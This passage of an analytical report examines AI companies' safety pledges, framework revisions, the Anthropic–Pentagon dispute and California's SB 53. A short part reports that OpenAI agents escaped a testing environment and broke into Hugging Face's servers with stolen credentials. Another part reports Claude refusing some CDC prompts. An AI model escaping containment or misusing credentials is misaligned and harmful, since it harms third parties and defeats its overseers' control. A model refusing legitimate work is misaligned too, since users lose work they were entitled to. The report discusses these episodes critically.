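OpenAI does devote substantial computing power to some kinds of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports the overhead of new monitoring that the company announced in August 2026. The match with the 20% pledge is a coincidence. Monitoring could count as a safety effort under Altman's 2024 wording, but it is part of running OpenAI's systems, whereas the 2023 pledge was for research on a problem that OpenAI had not solved.

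On this evidence OpenAI abandoned the plan it had announced, whether or not it broke the literal promise. Whether it deceived anyone is a separate question, on which Murati's reported remark matters more than the percentages. If OpenAI's leaders knew in July 2023 that the commitment was unrealistic, they made a promise they did not expect to keep. The remark came later and is second-hand, so a planning document from before the announcement would be much better evidence. A state would also have to show that the pledge mattered to consumers. The people most likely to have relied on it were AI researchers, since the announcement ended with an appeal for job applicants and Leike told the New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

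### Florida's version of the pledge

Paragraphs 139 to 142 of the Florida Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI cover the pledge and the team's end as part of an account of Altman's management. Florida dates the pledge to 2022, but OpenAI published it in July 2023. The error may come from the New Yorker's article, which also describes grand safety promises that Altman made while recruiting in late 2022. Florida also says that the team was to receive "20% of OpenAI's computing power", omitting that the pledge covered only computing power "secured to date" and would be spread over four years.

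The missing words change the size of the alleged shortfall. Florida compares 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute with 20% of it, so the company appears to have delivered between a twentieth and a tenth of what it promised. In the invented example, Florida's version would require 50 to 100 units a year instead of 5. The complaint also repeats the researchers' belief about better hardware without mentioning that OpenAI disputes it. Readers of the news coverage might not notice these omissions, because Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* gives the correct year and the four-year period as though they were in the complaint.

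Florida can correct the date and the wording, and its best evidence here does not depend on either. Florida quotes an email in which Leike told OpenAI's board that the company was putting product and revenue first, AI capabilities second, and "alignment and safety coming third". Because OpenAI advertises safety as its core mission, this warning from the head of the team is more useful to Florida than a disputed percentage.

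### One week of tests for GPT-4o

OpenAI had also promised the White House that it would test new models before releasing them. The best-documented dispute over that promise concerns GPT-4o, launched in May 2024. It was the first major model to go through the company's Preparedness Framework, which covers catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In July, The Washington Post reported that staff were invited to a launch party before testing began, and that testers then squeezed the evaluations into a single week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process."

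OpenAI denied cutting corners. A member of its preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, said that a week was enough to complete the tests but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it". The team had prepared for the short window with trial runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had agreed with Murati and other leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the tests revealed something alarming. OpenAI also held back some audio and visual features for further safety work and promised to allow more time in future.

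The White House text set no minimum length for testing, so a short test could satisfy it. It matters more whether a bad result could have stopped the launch. The party suggests that OpenAI had already decided to go ahead, while the fallback suggests that it could at least have held back the newest version. Even the employees who complained expected the model to pass. OpenAI probably did what its promise literally required, but it left its advisers little time to act on what the tests found.

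Florida alleges that OpenAI moved the launch forward to beat Google by a day, that proper testing required months, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. None of these claims appears in the Post's report, and Florida will need documents or witnesses to support them. The complaint quotes the word "squeezed" but omits the same person's view that a week was sufficient. In a footnote, Florida also says that the rushed review led Sutskever and Leike to leave. That is doubtful, at least for Sutskever, who had been absent from the company since Altman's return in November.

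The link between the short tests and the harms in the lawsuit is also weak. Florida says that several people who died or suffered delusions had used GPT-4o, and it blames the model's tendency to agree with users. But according to the complaint, that feature dates from 2025. Another week of testing for weapons and hacking risks in May 2024 would probably not have caught it, although broader tests of later updates might have.

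OpenAI has faced similar complaints since. Fortune (2026) twice reported that experts doubted the company had put in place the safeguards its framework required. The first time, OpenAI disputed that the framework required them. In November 2026, OpenAI said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was letting four outside organisations, including the evaluator METR, examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring on site. The arrangement has rules for publishing findings, so the public may be able to learn of another rushed test without depending on anonymous employees.

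## Safety frameworks that companies write and can rewrite

OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework it used to test GPT-4o in a week, and it can rewrite that framework, although California law now limits how. Its rivals can also rewrite their own safety frameworks within the same limits, including those they published to meet the Seoul deadline. Anthropic has kept the fullest record of its revisions, logging the changes across nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy issued between September 2023 and July 2026. The largest change ended its promise to pause development regardless of what its competitors did.

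### The original rule

Anthropic built the policy from if-then rules. If a model gained a dangerous ability that Anthropic had named, such as giving serious help with biological weapons to someone with only a basic scientific education, it had reached a capability threshold and needed a matching set of safeguards. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher numbers for stricter protection. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to hold the model back or pause its training. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

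Anthropic also had to upgrade its safeguards if it had "not yet determined" that a model was far enough below a threshold. Tests for dangerous abilities often give unclear results, and without this clause a company in a hurry could treat an unclear result as a pass.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not fully followed the first version of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. A new version of the policy took effect the same day and extended the interval between tests to six months, because Anthropic had found that frequent deadlines led to rushed tests. It also dropped the fixed safety margin. Few companies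 volunteer this kind of information, but Anthropic did relax a deadline it had missed, as critics of self-written rules expect companies to do.

### The ASL-3 safeguards

Claude Opus 4, released on 22 May 2025, was the first model to seriously test the if-then rule. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold for help with weapons, but it could not rule that out, so it applied the stricter ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, in line with its policy. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that these included a filter and a limit on outbound network traffic, which makes it harder to copy all of a model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company had started preparing the safeguards before any model needed them.

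But eight days before the release, Anthropic had changed what ASL-3 security meant. The standard had been meant to stop all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote and gave its reasons in the change log. It was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and thought they were more likely to get one by finding a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. The argument about jailbreaks is plausible, but it is weaker if a thief puts the weights online for anyone to use.

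Anthropic does not state in the change log whether it could have met the earlier standard, so it is unclear whether the company fixed a badly drafted rule or weakened a requirement it was about to fail.

### The end of the unilateral pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and was a complete rewrite. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, calls it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The most recent text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), sets the plans and recommendations side by side.

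| Ability | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to design new ones | Extend those protections to more uses and warn policymakers of specific dangers | Make the same case for well-funded teams, probably with much stronger security |
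| Dramatically speeding up AI research | Run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work, assess its models' alignment and obtain outside review | Make a strong case that neither state-backed attackers nor the company's own chief executive could misuse the models catastrophically |

The gap is widest in the last row. Anthropic promises to work on better security, but it does not promise to stop development until it has the level of security it recommends.

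Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It must then delay as long as it needs to make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case. It must then match them. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. A company rarely has clear evidence about its rivals' unreleased models, so these promises may seldom take effect.

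Anthropic gives a collective-action argument for the change. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models, which could leave the world less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything, and Mowshowitz asks why anyone else would make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Anthropic's argument is also flawed because the company already had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause regardless of what competitors do is only useful when they don't pause. Anthropic had come to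 take the disadvantages of the promise more seriously, but it had not learned that the promise was a mistake.

The argument may still be right. Whether pausing alone makes the world safer depends on how far ahead the company is, whether others would follow and how dangerous its own model is. The policy cannot settle these questions in advance.

### A threshold that moved before Anthropic reached it

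Under version 3.4, Anthropic crosses the threshold for automated AI research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI capabilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the earlier rate, and automation is plausibly a substantial part of the reason.

Doubling here means making two years of progress in one. Suppose developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, which is equivalent to a ninefold increase in scale. Doubling the pace would then require an 81-fold increase (nine times nine) in a year. A company whose researchers became twice as productive might fall far short of this, because twice the effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

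Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it again on 8 July. Under the July revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace steady or falling. Anthropic reasoned that the existing trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. This is a defensible reading of a threshold meant to detect a runaway process, but it also means that AI could be doing a very large share of the work without crossing it.

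METR then examined the models Anthropic had on 15 July, a week after the revision. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from these models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the "early warning threshold".

In a filing in early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-driven progress. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing, reports that Anthropic also warned in the filing that it might rewrite the policy, and that it had previously failed to notice such an acceleration until after it happened. On 9 November, Anthropic concluded in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day,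 it announced in a second filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes its explanation that it relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on its current models. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed progress.

Four months after the July revision, the company announced, based on a forecast, that it had crossed the threshold. This is evidence against the most cynical view of the revision, which is that the company changed the threshold to avoid crossing it.

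Twenty days after that filing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay that the policy did not clearly require. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company pushed back the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and that it could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) says the delay applies to the model's public release and its use by employees. The difference matters because a company that delays only the release already has a new model that it could misuse or lose.

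The delay supports Anthropic's claim that it will sometimes slow down without a rule forcing it to. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors did not immediately punish it. But nobody outside the company could have required the delay, and Anthropic alone will decide whether January's progress is satisfactory. Amodei (2026) announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which called stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company, and sometimes does not.

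### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind allow for rivals

OpenAI (2023) called the first version of its Preparedness Framework a "living document". Since April 2025, the framework has included a clause under which OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

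Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause, which encourages companies to use each other's lapses as excuses. The clause is stricter than Anthropic's later rewrite in one respect, because OpenAI can use it only after a competitor releases something dangerous, whereas Anthropic gave up its promise in anticipation of such a release. But outsiders can observe only one of OpenAI's conditions, the public announcement, and OpenAI judges the others itself.

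The same revision removed persuasion from the risks that OpenAI tracks under the framework. In the first version, the highest level for this risk covered a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, but Mowshowitz found this unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Dropping a risk can matter more than weakening a safeguard, because a company may never discover that a model has an ability the company no longer tests for.

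Another close reading, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment", largely because it specifies little about how much assurance safeguards must provide. OpenAI had also not yet worked out how it would respond to a model that reached its highest danger level, "Critical".

Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it twice in 2025. The framework's "critical capability levels" work much like Anthropic's thresholds. In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether other developers did. Anthropic reached a similar position a year later. All three companies have therefore published frameworks under which a competitor's behaviour can affect how much protection the company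 provides.

OpenAI and Anthropic also keep these frameworks separate from the documents they write to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal duties such as those under the European Union's AI Act, while the Preparedness Framework describes OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise handles California's requirements in separate compliance documents. Companies can have good reasons for this, since laws define catastrophic risk in different ways. But it means that a strong promise in a voluntary framework may not appear in the document a regulator would enforce.

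### Revision or breach

Defenders of revisable frameworks can point to rules that proved unsuitable. Anthropic's first policy required stricter safeguards once a model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own. A year later, Anthropic decided that this level of ability did not justify the ASL-3 standard and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompted more testing. The first policy also prescribed how much computing power to use in drawing out a model's abilities, though new research could easily make that figure obsolete. Keeping these rules fixed would have taken money and attention without making anyone much safer.

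The problem is that Anthropic made each of these judgments about itself. How much a revision should worry an outsider depends on how much notice the company gave, what reasons it offered, and whether it made the change before or after the old rule began to constrain it.

| Change | Anthropic's main reason | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing interval doubled, October 2024 | Rushed tests are worse tests | After a missed deadline |
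| More insiders excluded from security standard, May 2025 | Theft by staff is not the main danger | Eight days before the standard first applied |
| Unilateral pause dropped, February 2026 | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | More than eight months before Anthropic declared its research threshold met |
| Research threshold narrowed, July 2026 | A steady trend is not a runaway one | One week before the date of the models METR reviewed |

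Anthropic has published its reasons for every change in the table, but it does less well at giving notice. Its policy requires it to publish a new version only by the day it takes effect, so it can make changes without warning. Even a month's notice would let employees, customers and legislators object while the old promise still applied.

The timing of Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally looks better than that of its change to the security standard, but the margin was smaller than eight months suggests. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a lower threshold for automated research. Crossing that threshold would mainly have required Anthropic to write a case about the risks of misaligned models, so it was not avoiding an imminent pause. But it was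 losing the ability to show that its models were safely below the thresholds it had set.

Anthropic therefore dropped the pause by openly revising its framework rather than secretly breaching it. But people who had taken the original wording as a guarantee were let down, because Anthropic abandoned the promise once it thought it might one day have to keep it. Such a framework is useful for predicting what a company will do and as a standard for criticising it, but it gives much less protection when the company most wants to change its mind.

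### Who can check

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the company has assessed its risks adequately. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models being dangerous too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission, must also approve. At least 200 employees receive the full risk reports, and staff can report violations anonymously. An outside reviewer checks once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

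Anthropic grades itself on some of the remaining goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule, the company finished building an automated system for finding jailbreaks, after comparing the system's results with those of outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme. The goal was specific and dated, and the comparison was a sensible measure, but the company both ran the comparison and announced the result.

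Outside review is compulsory when a risk report covers a model past the research threshold and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see material that the public does not. Under this arrangement, METR was free to contradict Anthropic about whether the company's July models had crossed a threshold. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. Readers therefore have to take the reasons for METR's published conclusions largely on trust.

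Reviewers also depend on employees who will talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI has made it less clear what employees may say. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

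OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why it fired them. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press report, quotes OpenAI as saying that an investigation found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave the way he communicated with METR as the reason, without further detail, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also urged OpenAI to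 keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can be authorised to speak to an evaluator and still share something a confidentiality policy forbids, and a company can enforce a real policy more harshly against people whose disclosures embarrass it. The messages, and the rules OpenAI had given its staff about METR, would do much to settle the matter. Without them, an OpenAI employee who finds a problem has to guess how much they may tell an outside evaluator, and is safer saying less.

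## Promises about military use and surveillance

A company carries out its own safety framework but relies on customers to follow its usage policy. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are among the hardest customers to check, because much of their work is secret. OpenAI and Google have loosened their public limits on military work since 2024. Anthropic gave up most of its limits for the Pentagon but insisted on two, and in March 2026 the Pentagon excluded it as a security risk.

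### How OpenAI and Google changed their rules

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activities with a "high risk of physical harm", and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" separately under that heading. Read literally, the ban on "military and warfare" covered even an army's paperwork, though a lawyer could have argued that it applied only to activities with a high risk of physical harm. The new policy banned users from harming themselves or others, gave developing or using weapons as an example, and no longer mentioned the military. An army could now use the models for translation, logistics or defending its networks, but not to build or fire a weapon.

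In its change log, OpenAI described the update as making the policy clearer and more specific to each service. The Intercept, a news site, reported the deletion two days later. OpenAI then said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, secure open-source software. That is a good reason for a narrower ban, but a customer who read only the change log would not have learned that the ban had narrowed. The remaining rule was also open to interpretation. In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons manufacturer, on defences against drones, and a system that shoots down drones is arguably a weapon.

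Google's pledge dated from 2018, when thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its Maven contract lapse and published principles that listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In the same document, Google said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

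On 4 February 2025, Google removed the whole list. In its new principles, it promises human oversight and due diligence to keep its work in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". An employee who objected to a missile-guidance contract could previously point to the sentence that ruled it out, but Google could now take the contract if it judged the use lawful and its own oversight adequate.

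Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, introduced the new principles in a blog post. They cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security. They did not mention that Google had dropped its weapons pledge. Neither company kept advertising its old rule after dropping it, so a deception claim based on either change would be weak.

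### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by District Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used versions of Claude made for national security work. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always barred "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". At first the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

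That autumn, while discussing a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An agency might, for example, combine records that it may lawfully hold separately into a detailed picture of someone's life. A promise to obey the law gives little protection against such practices.

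The Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, Anthropic said in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic presumably meant to offer flexibility, but a commander could reasonably object to calling a supplier during an attack.

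Amodei met Secretary of War Pete Hegseth on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's rewritten safety framework took effect without its old promise to pause. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security while also threatening to label it a risk.

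Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", but required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

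### OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the ban. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its technology for all lawful purposes but said the technology would not direct autonomous weapons or carry out mass surveillance inside the United States. The contract language it published was narrower. It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

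OpenAI also relied on technical controls. It said it would supply its models only through the cloud, run its own safety filters and keep security-cleared staff involved. These controls could give OpenAI more practical influence than Anthropic had with its stricter contract. In an internal memo that leaked to the press, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". Amodei was a competitor who had just lost the business, but such filters do have a weakness. A filter can examine a request to rank targets, but it may not be able to detect whether a person will review the list before anyone fires.

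### Two designations and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company went to two courts. The 2010 law defines this as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 refers more broadly to "any person".

| | Designation under the older law | Designation under the 2018 law |
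|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | Blocked on 26 March | Left in force on 8 April |
| Decision | Unlawful, 27 August | Upheld 2–1, 25 September |
| Retaliation for speech | Found | Rejected |

Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond first. Much of the finding was based on timing. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without complaint, and nothing in the government's files mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government replied that it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused without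 saying so publicly.

The memo's technical case also weakened in court. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind. The remaining claim was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic.

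Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer's organisation, the America First Policy Institute, is close to the administration, but the D.C. Circuit took a similar view a month later. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

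Without any secret switch, a developer can train a model to refuse certain requests before delivering it, and the customer may discover the refusals only when it needs an answer. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency. Anthropic worked to fix the problem, and nothing in the California record suggests that the agency suspected malice. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it. Still, the refusals are better evidence for the majority's concern than the alleged back door.

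The two courts disagreed most sharply about the government's motive. In its April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the D.C. Circuit described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation. Judge Lin thought the government was reacting to what Anthropic had said about the refusal. The public insults, the threat to use the Defense Production Act and the friendly email of 4 March all support her reading. But even if she is right, the Pentagon had a legitimate reason to find another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do so. Lin herself wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its vendor. It is harder to say whether that reason also justified a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage a system.

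In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed with the D.C. Circuit majority about how the 2018 law defines a supply-chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

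*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's public record of the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and Anthropic could still lose after a rehearing.

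For now, the two rulings leave a narrower ban than the one Hegseth announced. The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems. It may also restrict contractors' use of Claude in Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order that contractors end all business with Anthropic.

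### The price of refusing

Anthropic told the California court that it forecast a cut to its 2026 revenue that could reach "multiple billions of dollars" if every measure stood. Lin's early order prevented some of the damage. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with concerns, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic still went public in November at a value of about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

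By April, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, Anthropic's newest model at the time, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling. The Pentagon nevertheless reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation in June, according to Miller (2026), *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*.

Anthropic knew the threatened penalty when it refused, and it could have avoided at least the immediate confrontation by signing. Its refusal is therefore stronger evidence of commitment than a promise that has never caused a company any loss. That evidence covers only these two limits, because Anthropic had already given up most of the others during the negotiations. The refusal also may not have prevented the uses Anthropic feared. Hegseth had told Amodei that many other vendors had never raised such concerns, and the Pentagon could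 turn to them.

In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors could become more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. If they keep such disputes private, the public will find it harder to learn when a company has abandoned a limit on military use.

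### When the model runs in a customer's system

Anthropic argued in court that it could not sabotage Claude, but its defence also showed that it could not supervise Claude, which was the main weakness of its usage policy. Lin called the policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts. The military version of Claude recorded risk scores for them, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the monitoring system could not block anything.

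The war with Iran began on 28 February, the day after the ban. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven, the programme Google had left in 2018, had become a targeting system built by the software company Palantir, and it reportedly ran Claude at the time. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, and Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

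In June, Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military has also said humans make the final calls. If so, the strike probably did not break Anthropic's policy, even if Claude helped select the target, because the policy barred lethal autonomous warfare but not analysis that a person uses to decide whom to attack. People who had heard only that Anthropic refused to let Claude power autonomous weapons might not have expected the policy to allow such analysis.

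The distinction also depends on how carefully the person checks. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. Many teams working at once could review each target properly, but a single officer approving a long list could not. Anthropic could not tell which was happening, so it could not know whether human approval was a real safeguard.

A contract could make such limits easier to enforce without giving the developer control over operations. For example, the Pentagon could let its inspector general, or an outside reviewer with security clearance, examine the risk scores and a sample of the prompts, and report any breach to both sides. The reviewer would have no power to interrupt a mission. The review would not stop misuse as it happened, but it would make a breach more likely to be discovered. Filters of the kind OpenAI described could act sooner, but they would revive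 the Pentagon's fear that a model would refuse at the wrong moment.

These limits also affect what a company can safely tell the public. It can truthfully say "Our policy prohibits mass surveillance of Americans" if the contract contains the ban. But if it cannot see how the customer uses its models, it has no sound basis for saying "Our models are not used for mass surveillance of Americans."

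## California's SB 53 and the legal duty to follow a published framework

Unlike a usage policy, which mainly binds the customer, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers since 1 January 2026 to publish a safety framework and follow it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. He had earlier vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, who calls the veto a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

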